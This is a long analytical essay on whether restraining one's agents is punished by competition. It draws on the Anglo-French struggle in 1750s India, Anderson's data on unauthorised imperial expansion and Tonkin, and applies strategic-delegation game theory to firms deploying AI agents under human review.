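By then both sides knew that Britain and France were at war. *Records of Fort St. George* lists copies of the King's declaration in a packet the company sent to Madras. The French settlement of Chandernagore lay upriver from Calcutta. Europeans in Bengal had traditionally kept out of each other's wars, largely because the nawab was strong enough to make them, but Clive's success removed that protection.

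The French proposed a treaty of neutrality soon after Clive arrived. The British agreed on condition that the French join them against the nawab, and the French declined. As the nawab marched on Calcutta, the British dropped the condition. Clive thought the offer too good to refuse, but he suspected the men at Chandernagore lacked the authority to accept it. They did not answer until 21 February, by which time the nawab had already made peace.

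The delay was a mistake. The French chief at Kasimbazar, a trading post near the nawab's capital, had warned his superior, the director at Chandernagore, that the nawab would owe the French nothing if he made peace with the British without French help. The chief advised him to settle with the British at once or join the nawab before that peace was made, but the director did neither in time.

Even so, the two sides drew up a treaty in February, and the British committee in Bengal agreed to recommend it to Watson. He refused to accept it unless it took effect immediately. The council at Chandernagore could not promise that on its own authority, and Watson told the Admiralty that he would not negotiate with people who had no power to conclude a treaty. The talks collapsed in early March.

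The French suspected that the British had only been stalling. Dodwell finds no support for this in the documents, and he thinks that Watson's refusal surprised Clive. The company's servants had been ready to accept joint restraint, but Watson, an officer of the Crown, stopped them, much as the cabinet had stopped the wider neutrality scheme in London. His objection was reasonable, though, because an agreement with Chandernagore would have bound him while leaving the French at Pondicherry free to reject it.

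Clive moved against Chandernagore at once. The nawab had forbidden an attack, but he feared an Afghan invasion and wanted British help, so he gave a very ambiguous permission. Clive called on the French to surrender on 13 March and took the outer defences the next day. Watson's ships arrived on the 23rd, and the French surrendered after three hours of heavy fire. Although Britain had declared war, it was the British in Bengal who decided to end neutrality there.

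The French were short of soldiers in Bengal largely because they were still pursuing Dupleix's policy in the Deccan. Leyrit claimed that orders from Europe kept him out of Bengal, but he also said he had sent every available man to Bussy, which Dodwell finds a more convincing reason. The Nizam had let Bussy return to his service in August 1756, after a siege at Hyderabad that French reinforcements helped to end.

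### Plassey

Clive should now have gone back to Madras, and in April the council there, to which he was answerable, complained bitterly that he had not. He was afraid to leave because Siraj-ud-daula was writing to Bussy for help and sheltering French fugitives, and Clive expected him to break the treaty as soon as the Madras troops had gone.

A conspiracy offered the British a way out. The nawab had frightened or insulted most of the powerful men at his court, and the Seths, the great Hindu bankers of Bengal, wanted to replace him. They first proposed a minor figure, and the British took a firm interest only when the candidate became Mir Jafar, the chief military commander. On 1 May Clive and the company's Select Committee in Bengal agreed to support him.

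Mir Jafar promised to compensate the British for their losses, cede them land near Calcutta, pay for their troops when he used them and treat their enemies as his own. The last promise would shut the French out of Bengal. A separate agreement gave 40 lakhs to the army and navy and 12 lakhs to the Select Committee. The committee's members, who were deciding for the company whether to overthrow a ruler, therefore stood to make a fortune if they did.

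Clive marched on 13 June with 800 Europeans and 2,200 sepoys. The nawab had about 50,000 horsemen at Plassey, south of his capital, and Mir Jafar's messages were vague. On 21 June Clive held a council of war, which voted to keep the army where it was. He agreed with the majority, then changed his mind within an hour. He had asked the Select Committee what to do, but he crossed the river towards the enemy before its reply could reach him. The committee told him in its reply to force a decisive battle if he had any prospect of winning.

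On 23 June the nawab's artillery opened the battle. British fire kept his army at a distance, and after a shower of rain it withdrew to its camp. The British then stormed part of the defences. Mir Jafar's forces had done nothing all day. The nawab fled on the advice of a minister who was in the plot, and his army broke up. Mir Jafar's son soon had the nawab killed.

Of all the events of these years, Plassey best fits the common reading. British agents acted without orders from London and against the wishes of the council that had sent them, and they gained control of the richest province in India. The battle came only seven weeks after the decision to support Mir Jafar, too soon for even one letter to reach London, so the directors could not have stopped Clive. Their reaction suggests that they would not have tried very hard. When Clive told them about the money he had received, their chairman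 congratulated him.

Plassey was also unusual for Madras officers. According to Dodwell, Madras policy had been to support existing princes rather than set up new ones. Setting up new princes had been Dupleix and Bussy's method, and Clive's position beside Mir Jafar closely resembled Bussy's beside the Nizam.

### Masulipatam and Pondicherry

By the time of Plassey the French government had stopped trying to keep the peace in India and was sending an army. About 1,000 royal soldiers reached Pondicherry in September 1757. The comte de Lally followed in April 1758 with another 1,000 and some artillery. He had orders to drive out the British and to destroy every settlement he took. He captured Fort St David within five weeks of landing, then called Bussy south to join him. He besieged Madras in December but withdrew in February 1759, when ships from Bombay brought British reinforcements.

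While Lally was busy in the south, Clive saw a chance to revive the old plan against the French in the Deccan. Ananda Razu, a local ruler on the northern coast, had rebelled against the French and asked for British help. Clive persuaded a reluctant Bengal council to send Colonel Francis Forde with 500 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys, half his force. The directors had wanted such an attack in 1755, but this time Clive made the decision.

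Forde beat the French near Rajahmundry in December 1758 and reached Masulipatam the following March. The French had cut off a convoy carrying his money, and his European troops mutinied over pay and plunder. The Nizam was approaching with an army, and Forde was running low on gunpowder. On the night of 7 April he sent just over 300 Europeans and a battalion of sepoys over the damaged walls while other troops made false attacks elsewhere. They captured the town from a garrison of about 400 French regulars and 100 officers and civilians. In May the Nizam agreed to expel the French and granted the surrounding country to the British.

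The last campaign depended far more on the government in London, which sent a new battalion under Colonel Eyre Coote. The battalion was meant for Bengal, but the authorities at Madras kept it when it landed in October 1759. In January 1760 Coote defeated Lally at Wandiwash, between Madras and Pondicherry. He then took the smaller French posts one by one and closed in on Pondicherry with the navy's help. The War Office even promoted a better-connected officer over Coote. Coote was about to leave for Bengal, but that officer was wounded in September and Coote stayed to finish the siege. Lally surrendered on 15 January 1761, after the people of the town had eaten their dogs and cats.

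Coote and the admiral wanted the King to decide Pondicherry's fate, since his forces had taken it. Pigot produced letters patent of 1758 that gave the company the right to dispose of captured places, and he threatened to stop paying the royal troops and ships unless he got the town. The commanders handed it over, and the company's men began to demolish it.

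## Did the recall cost France its position in India?

The idea that France threw away an empire in 1754 began with Dupleix himself. He spent his last years in a public quarrel with the company, published a memoir against it in 1759, and died poor. Dodwell thinks many later historians took their account of the recall from Dupleix's side. According to Lyall, French writers of his own day commonly accused their government of giving up a contest it had nearly won and deserting the man who had shown how to win it.

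Some British writers agreed. Malleson, in *Dupleix and the Struggle for India by the European Nations*, called the chapters that lead up to Dupleix's fall "A great Man wrestling with Fortune" and "Too Heavily Handicapped". He believed that French governments "judged almost entirely by results" and made a scapegoat of any agent who failed, without asking what resources the agent had. His example was François Caron, founder of the first French trading post in India, whom the government ordered home in the 1670s after an expedition to Ceylon failed. The complaint fits Caron better than Dupleix, because Paris told Dupleix in 1752 to stop making conquests, apparently before it had heard of any serious defeat.

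Dupleix's admirers had a better case when they called him a pioneer. James Mill, the historian of British India, credited the French with the two discoveries that made the conquest possible: that Indian armies could not withstand European discipline, and that Europeans could easily teach this discipline to Indian soldiers. Lyall doubts that these were discoveries, since a seventeenth-century French traveller had already remarked that one good European division would easily defeat the whole Mughal army. But he and Dodwell accept that the British followed Dupleix's lead. Clive wrote in 1762 that the British had done to the French exactly what the French had meant to do to them.

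Historians disagree about whether France could have won if it had kept Dupleix, but they do not divide by nationality. Cultru and Marion, both French, take the same side as Lyall and Dodwell. Marion argued in a study of French finances between 1749 and 1754 that keeping Dupleix would not have materially changed the result.

### Was Dupleix short of men?

Between 1750 and 1753 the French company sent out 2,645 recruits, of whom 2,500 reached India, while the British company sent 1,258 to Madras. Dodwell compared these numbers, using Cultru's figures for the French, to test the claim by Dupleix's defenders that Paris sent him too few soldiers while London supported Saunders.

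That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Madras also kept some 600 recruits meant for Bengal and received nearly 300 more Europeans from Bengal and Bombay. Dupleix still got more men, and he had started with more, about 1,200 Europeans against 800. Including the starting garrisons, he had roughly 3,700 men over the course of the war, and the British had fewer than 3,000.

The French troops may have been worse than the British. Dupleix called his recruits rascals and children, and the French company's agent found that prisons were his best source of them. But the British company recruited in much the same way, through a man of notorious character. Only about 500 of the 1,800 recruits who landed at Madras were Swiss, though some historians credit the British victories around Trichinopoly to Swiss professionals. Dodwell thinks the main difference was the severe discipline that Lawrence imposed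 on his men and junior officers, which ministers in Paris could hardly have supplied by sending more ships.

Dupleix also chose to fight in two places. By the middle of 1753 he had about 900 Europeans in the Deccan, several hundred miles from Trichinopoly. That was more than his whole advantage in numbers, and more than the 855 Europeans Lawrence commanded the following February. Dodwell believes Bussy and his force would have turned the war in the south if Dupleix had kept them there.

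The Deccan force also cost about 29 lakhs of rupees a year, nearly three times the average yearly value of the cargoes that Pondicherry was sending to France. The Nizam was supposed to pay for it, but by June 1753 he was more than three months behind. In late 1752 Bussy had concluded that he could not keep the Nizam in power much longer and proposed withdrawing to the coast, but Dupleix indignantly told him to stay. Dupleix was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of men at Trichinopoly, and if the ministry had sent him more men, he might have sent them north too.

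### The war that France did lose

The French held the same territory in India in 1756 as on the day Dupleix left, which suggests that the recall itself did not ruin them. Lyall finds that the settlement of 1754 left them clearly worse off in only two ways, through the loss of Dupleix and the tacit recognition of Muhammad Ali as nawab of the Carnatic. The recognition was a real concession, since France had spent five years trying to install someone else. But the French lost their forts, their revenues and finally Pondicherry in the war that began in 1756.

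Some of Dupleix's admirers partly admit this. Malleson also blamed Lally, the French commander in that war, for ruining the French cause by calling Bussy away from the Deccan in 1758. Dodwell rejects the charge, but if it were true, France must still have had a position to lose four years after the recall.

Lyall himself attributes France's loss of its position in India to sea power. In 1755 France had 67 ships of the line, the large warships that fought fleet battles, and 31 frigates. Britain had 131 men-of-war and 81 frigates. A European settlement in India depended on ships for recruits, money and stores, and both Madras and Pondicherry stood on an open coast where an enemy fleet could attack them.

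Having the larger navy overall did not guarantee control of a particular coast. Britain already had the larger navy in 1746, when a French squadron from Mauritius landed about two thousand men and captured Madras. But a storm then shattered the French squadron, and when the British ships came back in strength, the French troops had to retreat to Pondicherry. At the peace, France returned Madras to get back Louisbourg, a fortress in North America that the British had taken.

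The unofficial war of 1749–54 had hidden this weakness. Because Britain and France were at peace, their fleets could not fight, and Dupleix could use his larger army without worrying much about the sea. His successors lost that protection as soon as the two countries went to war. British ships let the British replace their losses and try again, which was much harder for the French. The ships did not guarantee victory, as the failed British siege of Pondicherry in 1748 had shown.

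Dodwell adds a second cause, money from Bengal. After Plassey the British could draw on a province far richer than the Carnatic, and he thinks this money kept the Madras army together until it had beaten Lally and taken Pondicherry. This part of the story supports the common reading, because British agents won Bengal by acting without orders. But France did not give up Bengal by recalling Dupleix, since he had never controlled it. Dodwell also points out that the soldiers who won Bengal came from the army Britain had built up at Madras to fight Dupleix. By refusing to hold back, Dupleix had helped to strengthen the army that later defeated his successors.

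### Would Dupleix have changed the result?

If Dupleix had stayed, the British might have kept out of Bengal for years, which is a better argument for keeping him than the ones his admirers used. Madras could spare the troops to recover Calcutta in October 1756 only because the Carnatic was at peace. If Dupleix had still been fighting around Trichinopoly, the council would have had few men to send. Without Bengal's money, the British might not have been able to finish the siege of Pondicherry.

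But that would have required two more years of war, and it is hard to see who would have paid for them. The French company and its ally Mysore were both running out of money, and the British had just received a royal regiment and a squadron. Robert Orme, who wrote the standard early history of the war, thought that each side had about two thousand Europeans by the end of 1754 and that the British would have won because their troops were much better. Even if Saunders was right to think the French army was stronger, a quick French victory was unlikely, since Dupleix had failed to take Trichinopoly in three years.

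This is also an argument for continuing the war rather than for keeping Dupleix, because another governor with orders to fight would have tied down the Madras troops just as well. Nobody in Paris in 1753 could have foreseen that a nawab would capture Calcutta three years later.

Dupleix might have been quicker than Leyrit to help the French in Bengal, where he had once lived and traded. But Leyrit was short of troops for Bengal because he was supporting Bussy in the Deccan, and Dupleix had been just as determined to keep Bussy there. French power in the Deccan depended on a few hundred Europeans, the goodwill of a prince who could not pay them, and Bussy's personal skill. Lyall follows Marion in thinking that no governor could have made it secure while Britain controlled the sea.

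France probably lost something by the recall. Dupleix had energy and influence that Godeheu and Leyrit lacked, and a settlement that left Muhammad Ali in place gave the British a friendly ruler in the Carnatic. But the case that these losses decided the later war is weak.

### What the British company won

The four-step argument about competition assumes that a rival gains by taking what the restrained side leaves. The British company gained territory, but it is less clear whether it gained as a business. Shovlin points out that the British government had to save it from bankruptcy in 1773 and again in 1783, because the cost of governing and defending its possessions threatened to use up the profits of its trade. In 1793 Henry Dundas, a government minister, said of the company, "They prospered while they were merchants, and they have never prospered since".

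The directors in both countries had predicted something like this in the early 1750s. The two rescues show that beating the French did not make the British company safe, but they do not prove that it would have done better without an empire. The French company was already deep in debt when the war ended in 1748, before Dupleix made his conquests, and a government may rescue a company because it has become too valuable to lose.

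Victory did not give the directors in London better control of their agents either. Dodwell writes that by 1764 the authorities at Calcutta were as helpless as those at Pondicherry had been in 1758, because both had let their servants grow rich from Indian politics. The directors banned private presents and ordered a cut in the officers' field allowance, which was twice the Madras rate, but the council at Calcutta ignored both orders.

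Clive had to return to India in 1765 to enforce them. The next spring, although a Maratha army was approaching, the officers of all three brigades in Bengal agreed to resign together unless they got their allowance back. Clive refused, brought in officers from Madras and relied on the sepoys, who stayed loyal, and the conspiracy collapsed. The company had not controlled the agents who conquered Bengal for it, and it nearly lost its army there to them.

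The people of Bengal suffered far more than the shareholders did. After Clive's first departure in 1760, his successors failed to control either the nawab or their own subordinates, and the company had to conquer the province a second time. In 1765 it took over the collection of Bengal's taxes but declined responsibility for governing most of the province. Dodwell defends this by arguing that the company had nobody fit to govern, which is probably true. The famine of 1769–70 killed a very large number of people. These losses were external, meaning that they fell on people other than the firm whose agents caused them, so they gave the company little reason to restrain its agents.

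Shovlin thinks that a lasting settlement in 1754 could have spared everyone much of this. The two companies might have divided the coast into commercial spheres and left sovereignty with Indian rulers, which he believes would have been better for the British company, Britain and the peoples of India. He admits that such speculation is uncertain. The companies wanted an agreement, but the British cabinet had blocked their plan for neutrality, and officers on both sides could make fortunes by breaking any promise to stay out of Indian politics. So the settlement was possible, but it would have needed much better enforcement than either company had yet managed.

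### How unusual was Dupleix?

One case cannot show whether restraint usually ends badly. In *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024), the political scientist Nicholas Anderson collected 258 cases of territorial expansion by great powers between 1816 and 2014 to find out how often people at the edge of an empire took land before anyone in the capital had agreed to it.

Anderson included a case only if the power gained the land by coercion and meant to keep it, and another people or state already lived there or claimed it. This left out temporary occupations and purchases such as Alaska. He then tried to find out who had ordered each acquisition. He coded it as intentional if leaders in the capital had approved it in advance, and as inadvertent if one primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that agents on the spot had acted without approval.

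Anderson could classify 251 of the cases, and 55 of those, or 22%, were inadvertent. They include Singapore, which Stamford Raffles acquired for Britain in 1819, and Manchuria, which the Japanese army overran in 1931–32. Anderson suspects the true share is higher, because leaders who have lost control of their agents have good reason to hide it.

Inadvertent acquisitions were much more common where communication was slow. They made up 38% of acquisitions where the territory had no telegraph station, compared with 8% where it had one. After Anderson controlled for the passage of time, distance from the capital and several other factors, a telegraph station still lowered the chance that an acquisition was inadvertent by about 23 percentage points. Dupleix could act for more than a year before Paris was able to answer him, so he worked in the conditions where inadvertent acquisitions were most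 common.

The other strong influence was the risk of conflict. Anderson called an acquisition risky if, for example, the land belonged to a strong regional state, another great power or a great power's ally, or if it bordered a great power. Of the risky acquisitions, 9% were inadvertent, compared with 32% of the others. After the same adjustments as before, the difference was 14 percentage points. This result is less solid than the one for the telegraph, because it loses statistical significance when Anderson controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where a large share of the unauthorised acquisitions took place.

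Anderson traces the pattern to what happens when news of a conquest reaches the capital. The agent has already spent money and lives on it, so giving it up looks like a waste. Politicians and newspapers rally to their countrymen, and ministers worry that a retreat will look weak. These pressures push leaders to keep land they would never have ordered anyone to take. Fear of a war or a serious crisis, above all with another great power, is the main pressure against keeping it. Leaders sometimes refuse for other reasons. In 1835, a British minister gave up the Transkei region of South Africa partly because the public was disgusted by the treatment of its people.

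The statistics cannot directly test this explanation because they cover only successful acquisitions. Attempts that a government quietly disowned leave few traces in the records. The figures compare unauthorised gains with authorised ones, so they do not show how often leaders gave land back. Anderson instead relies on pairs of detailed cases, in which leaders kept the gain in one case and refused it in the other.

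### Tonkin, given back and taken again

The French pair comes from Tonkin, now northern Vietnam. In 1873 France ruled the south of the country from Saigon, and its governor there, Admiral Dupré, wanted the north as well. The prime minister told him not to involve France in Tonkin for any reason. According to Anderson, Dupré nevertheless sent a young naval officer, Francis Garnier, to Hanoi with about eighty men, officially to settle a dispute over a French arms dealer.

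Within five days of arriving, Garnier had decided to attack. Reinforcements and the dealer's private guards brought his force to about 450, and on 20 November he took the citadel of Hanoi in less than two hours. Over the next month his men captured the main towns of the Red River delta. On 21 December Garnier led only eighteen men out of Hanoi after retreating enemies, who ambushed and killed him.

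The French government ordered a complete withdrawal within days of hearing of his death. Prussia and its German allies had defeated France less than three years before, and France had no allies. The navy minister had warned Dupré in September that Britain and Germany would resent a French conquest in the east and might retaliate against France in Europe. By February 1874 the French troops had left, and in March France signed a treaty that recognised Vietnamese authority over Tonkin.

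Eight years later another naval officer, Henri Rivière, went to Hanoi with orders to avoid gunfire. He took the citadel in April 1882, and the government neither disowned him nor told him to go further. The following March he took a second citadel, at Nam Dinh, partly to force ministers to make up their minds. He too died in an ambush outside Hanoi, in May 1883. This time France kept Tonkin. Ministers felt that national honour was at stake and thought the risk of a wider war was small, but by December France was at war with China.

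Tonkin suggests that competition does not always punish restraint. In 1874, restraint appealed to Paris because rivals might have retaliated if France had kept its gain. Machault had a similar reason to be careful in 1753, but he removed the agent and kept the land, a compromise that does not fit neatly into Anderson's choice between accepting a conquest and rejecting it.

France lost little by its restraint in Tonkin, since no rival moved in and the territory was still there to conquer nine years later. The results of the other refusals in Anderson varied. The United States declined Texas in 1836–37 because it feared war with Mexico, then annexed it in 1845. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881 after holding it for almost ten years. Germany refused the claims that the adventurer Carl Peters had staked out in Kenya and Uganda because it did not want a quarrel with Britain, and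 Britain went on to rule both. East Africa is the only one of these cases in which the rival clearly got what the restrained power had given up. Anderson chose the cases to explain why leaders refuse, so we cannot use them to judge how often a power loses by refusing. They do show that a rival can give leaders a reason to refuse, as well as take what they give up.

### When a defeat counts as restraint punished

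Four conditions should hold before we conclude that an act of restraint caused a defeat that followed it.

1. The restraint was real.
2. The rival was unrestrained.
3. The prize lasted.
4. No other strength decided the outcome.

Restraint requires the agents to stop doing something that could have brought an advantage. France achieved this in the Carnatic, where its troops stopped fighting the British, but not in the Deccan, where Bussy kept campaigning and collecting revenue. An order does not count as restraint if the agents ignore it or the principal never means to enforce it. If we counted Rivière's orders to avoid gunfire, we would have to say that France restrained itself in Tonkin while conquering it.

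For the recall to have cost France its position, the British must also have been free to act and have used that freedom to take what France gave up. Their record is mixed. The president at Bombay stopped the attack on Bussy that the directors had planned, but in Bengal British agents did as they liked. Their success there is not enough, because France may never have had a chance at Bengal. To connect Bengal with the recall, we would have to show that Dupleix could have kept the British out.

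Whether the British gain lasted depends on who is supposed to have won it. British rule in Bengal lasted for generations, so the British state's gain was durable. The company's profits did not last, and its shareholders needed the government's help within sixteen years of Plassey. If a rival overreaches, the restrained side may end up better off, or at least no worse off. But even a short-lived gain can do permanent damage if the rival destroys the restrained side before the gain fades.

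Of these conditions, the French case most clearly fails the last. Britain had about twice as many major warships and, from 1757, Bengal's money. Either advantage could have defeated France even if it had never restrained its agents. To show that the recall made the difference, we would need a case in which the two sides had similar ships and funds but only one restrained its agents, and such cases are rare. The same problem arises when a firm starts checking its agents' work and then loses customers, because it may also have had higher prices or a worse product than its competitor.

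## When does competition punish the side that holds its agents back?

Historical rivals rarely differ only in how they treat their agents, but an economist can model two that do. Whether a firm in such a model earns less by holding its agents back than by pushing them depends on how the rivals compete. In some markets it earns more, even if its rival carries on as before.

### Choosing an agent with different aims

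Strategic delegation means giving an agent aims that differ from the principal's in order to change how rivals behave. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1960, giving as one example "the conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". A ruler may be reluctant to carry out a threat, so nobody believes it. If he puts a general who would gladly carry it out in charge of the army, his enemies believe the threat, and he may never have to act on it.

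John Vickers opened a 1985 paper, *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, with that passage and applied the idea to companies. In his example, one firm has a market to itself and another is deciding whether to enter. Entry is profitable only if the first firm does not fight. Once the newcomer has entered, fighting would cost the first firm more than sharing the market, so an owner who cares only about profit will share it. The newcomer expects this, so it enters. But if the first firm has a manager who is known to like a fight, the newcomer stays away, and the firm keeps the whole market and earns more than it would under a manager who tried to maximise profit.

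*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) extended the argument to rivals already in the same market. In both papers, owners first choose their managers' incentives, and the managers then compete. The owners want only profit, but they can reward managers partly for sales. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows how the other firm rewards its manager, because firms seldom change these contracts and managers would learn about them through repeated dealings.

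We can apply these models to a firm that uses AI agents by treating the agent as the manager and its instructions and limits as the pay scheme. The models then assume that the agent pursues exactly the aim it is given, makes no costly mistakes and harms nobody outside the market. They cover the commercial effects of a pushy or cautious agent, but not the errors that human review is supposed to catch.

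### When firms choose how much to sell

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 130 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Economists call this Cournot competition.

If both managers simply maximise profit, the firms' outputs are *q*₁ = (120 − *q*₂)/2 and *q*₂ = (120 − *q*₁)/2, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the outputs of the first and second firm. Both equations hold when each firm produces 40 units. The price is then 50, so each unit earns a profit of 40 and each firm makes 1,600.

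Now suppose the first owner pays its manager as if each unit sold earned 24 more than it does. The owner can recover the bonus by lowering the manager's fixed salary, so the scheme changes the manager's behaviour without adding to the firm's costs. The manager's rule becomes *q*₁ = (144 − *q*₂)/2, while the rival's rule stays the same. The first firm now produces 56 units and the rival 32, so the price falls to 42 and each unit earns 32. The first firm makes a profit of 1,792 and the rival 1,024.

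If both owners use the scheme, each firm produces 48 units, the price falls to 34, and each makes 24 × 48 = 1,152.

| First firm's profit / rival's profit | Rival restrains its manager | Rival pushes its manager |
|---|---|---|
| First firm restrains its manager | 1,600 / 1,600 | 1,024 / 1,792 |
| First firm pushes its manager | 1,792 / 1,024 | 1,152 / 1,152 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by one choice whatever the other does, but both would do better if both chose differently. If the rival restrains its manager, pushing raises the first firm's profit from 1,600 to 1,792. If the rival pushes, pushing raises it from 1,024 to 1,152. So both firms push, and each makes 448 less than if both had held back. Dupleix's claim that neutrality would hand allies to the British has the same form.

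Announcing an aggressive policy works for the owner here because the rival responds by leaving the owner's firm more of the market. When the first firm's manager sells 16 more units, the price falls, and the rival's best response is to produce 8 fewer.

Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, both owners would settle on the bonus of 24 if they could choose any amount. Against a rival that restrained its manager, an owner would do slightly better with a bonus of 30, which would bring in 1,800.

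Customers, however, gain because the price falls from 50 to 34. Sklivas found that markets of this kind end up closer to perfect competition than they would if managers simply maximised profit. Restraint in this example means keeping output down and prices up. It has nothing to do with safety, and a regulator might well prefer that the firms produce more.

The effect also weakens as more firms compete. With ten identical firms instead of two, the bonus each owner would choose drops from 24 to about 10.7, because no single firm can make the others cut their output by much. Fershtman and Judd show that the effect disappears as the number of firms grows without limit. It is also absent under monopoly, where there is no rival to influence. Strategic delegation therefore matters mainly in markets with a few large competitors.

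Even with two firms, the result depends on timing. Mujumdar and Pal, in *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*, let the managers produce in two periods instead of one. If production costs stay level or fall moderately, one possible outcome is that one owner tells its manager to maximise profit and the other tells its manager to maximise sales revenue. The profit-maximising manager, who is not pushed to raise sales, then leads the market and the other follows. The leader's firm may earn more because its manager can move first.

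### When firms choose prices

The result reverses if the firms set prices and sell products that are similar but not identical. In a simple example, each firm sells 120 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing.

A manager who maximises profit sets a price equal to a quarter of the sum of 120 and the rival's price. If both firms have such managers, each firm charges 40, sells 80 units and makes 3,200.

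This time the owner can restrain its manager by charging the manager 7.5 for every unit sold. Like the bonus in the first example, the charge is internal bookkeeping, so the money stays in the firm. The charge makes the manager less eager for sales, and the manager's best price becomes a quarter of the sum of 135 and the rival's price. If only one firm does this, its price rises to 44 and its rival's to 41. The restrained firm sells 73 units and makes 3,212, while the rival sells 82 and makes 3,362. If both firms restrain their managers, both prices rise to 45, and each firm sells 75 units and makes 3,375.

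| First firm's profit / rival's profit | Rival restrains its manager | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm restrains its manager | 3,375 / 3,375 | 3,212 / 3,362 |
| First firm does not | 3,362 / 3,212 | 3,200 / 3,200 |

A firm now gains slightly by restraining its manager, whatever its rival does. It gains 12 if the rival does nothing and 13 if the rival restrains its own manager too.

The sign changes because the rival responds differently. In the first example, when a firm holds back, its rival expands. In the second, when a firm raises its price by 4, its rival raises its own by 1, since it can now charge more without losing as many customers. The rival's increase sends some customers back to the restrained firm. Economists call the first kind of choice strategic substitutes, because when one side does more, the other wants to do less. They call the second kind strategic complements,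 because the two sides move in the same direction.

The lone restrained firm is better off than it would have been without restraint, but it still makes 150 less than its rival. Someone comparing the two firms' accounts would probably conclude, wrongly, that the market had punished restraint. The gap could do harm later if the rival used its extra profit to take over the market, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

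The example gives the owners the option of a 7.5 charge, but if they could choose any charge, both would settle on about 5.5 and make about 3,332 each. They would still fall short of the 3,600 each that they would make by fixing prices together at 60. According to Sklivas, firms that compete on price in this way behave more like a cartel than they otherwise would, so customers lose from the restraint.

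The internal charge costs the firm nothing, but a reviewer's time costs money, so this example does not prove that human review pays for itself. If a lone firm really spent 7.5 on checking each unit, with the same effect on prices, its profit would fall from 3,200 to about 2,665. If both firms did so, each would make about 2,813. The rival's less aggressive pricing would offset only a small part of the expense, so to pay for itself, checking would also have to prevent losses or attract customers.

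*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that the contrast between the two markets disappears if owners have enough power over their managers' incentives. With straight-line demand and constant unit costs, an owner has enough power if it can base those incentives on a mix of its own profit and its rival's. Fershtman and Judd left out rewards for a rival's profit, partly because a court might treat them as a way of colluding. An AI agent could follow an instruction to weigh a rival's profit as easily as any other, but the same legal objection would presumably apply.

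What a firm's AI agents do is a rough guide to which example fits it better. Agents that bid for a limited number of contracts or buy up scarce stock are closer to the first, because a firm can't have what its rival's agents have already taken. Agents that quote prices to customers are closer to the second.

### What the rival can see

In both examples, the rival has to know the owner's policy to respond to it. Suppose the first owner in the quantity example gives its manager the bonus of 24 in secret. The rival's manager expects ordinary competition and still produces 40 units. The first manager produces 52, which lowers the price to 38. Because the rival doesn't cut its output in response, the first firm makes a profit of 1,456 instead of 1,600.

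Secret restraint fails for the same reason. If the owner in the price example hides the 7.5 charge from its rival, the rival keeps its price at 40. The owner's firm sets its own price at 43.75 and makes about 3,172, which is 28 less than if the owner had left its manager alone.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract rivals cannot see can't commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Rivals then expect the agent to act just as the principal would. But Katz thought these conditions usually fail. A principal may have to share risk with an agent or give it a reason to work, and the terms that do this can also make the agent tougher or softer towards rivals. Rivals can believe this commitment because the principal has its own reasons for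 the terms.

The same reasoning may apply to human review. If a bank makes its agents wait for approval because its auditors require it, competitors can expect the rule to last even though they never see the agents' settings. They would find that harder to believe if the bank had adopted the rule only to influence them.

Rivals also need to expect that the policy will not change. A 1988 research summary published by the National Science Foundation lists three conditions under which economists already understood that a contract would bind an agent in this way: only one side can use an agent, the other players can see the contract, and everyone knows that nobody can renegotiate it. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) relaxes the last condition by letting principals announce contracts publicly and then rewrite them secretly. The announcement can still have some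 effect, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how much the rival's actions directly hurt or help the principal.

Firms that deploy agents do not meet these conditions well. Several competitors can use agents at once, none of them can see the others' settings, and any of them can change a setting overnight. This weakens the case that competition punishes restraint, because a firm gains little by making its agents aggressive if its rivals do not notice and back off. It weakens the argument from the price example just as much. The problem may be smaller where agents deal with the public all day, since a competitor could learn how they behave by watching their prices or buying from them.

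Programmed agents can also strengthen a commitment, as long as their owner cannot easily interfere. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player who sent it. Players can also make their commitments conditional. Each firm could, for instance, instruct its agent to hold back only if the other firm's agent has the same instruction. In the quantity example, these instructions would make 1,600 each possible, because neither firm could push its agent without releasing the other's from restraint.

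Some experiments support this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they had to act through an agent programmed in advance. Choosing the agent beforehand seems to keep people from changing course in anger at the other side's last move. The review also cites other studies in which people who delegated were more selfish and even cheated. The favourable experiments also used agents that followed a fixed program, a stricter condition than most firms impose on an AI agent.

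### When the same firms meet again

The prisoner's dilemma in the first example assumes that the owners choose once. If they choose every year and each can see what the other did the year before, restraint can last without any contract.

Suppose that each owner restrains its manager as long as the other does, and that both push their managers forever once either has done so. An owner that pushes its manager first makes 1,792 instead of 1,600 that year, a gain of 192, but 1,152 instead of 1,600 in every later year, a loss of 448. If one unit of next year's profit is worth *d* today, the later losses are worth 448 × *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which equals 192 when *d* is 0.3. Restraint can therefore last if the owners value a unit of next year's profit at 30% or more of a unit of this year's.

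Most firms easily meet that standard if they consider only interest. At an interest rate of 10%, next year's profit is worth about 91% of this year's. But *d* also depends on the chance that the rivalry ends. An owner who thinks there is a three-in-four chance that new technology will have replaced the product by next year will value next year's profit at no more than 25% of this year's, and will break the pattern now.

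Restraint is also harder to sustain when rivals respond slowly. If the rival takes four years to react, the owner that pushes gains the extra 192 in each of those years, and the required value of *d* rises from 30% to about 74%. An East India company whose directors heard of a breach a year late would have found restraint harder to sustain than two firms that could watch each other's output.

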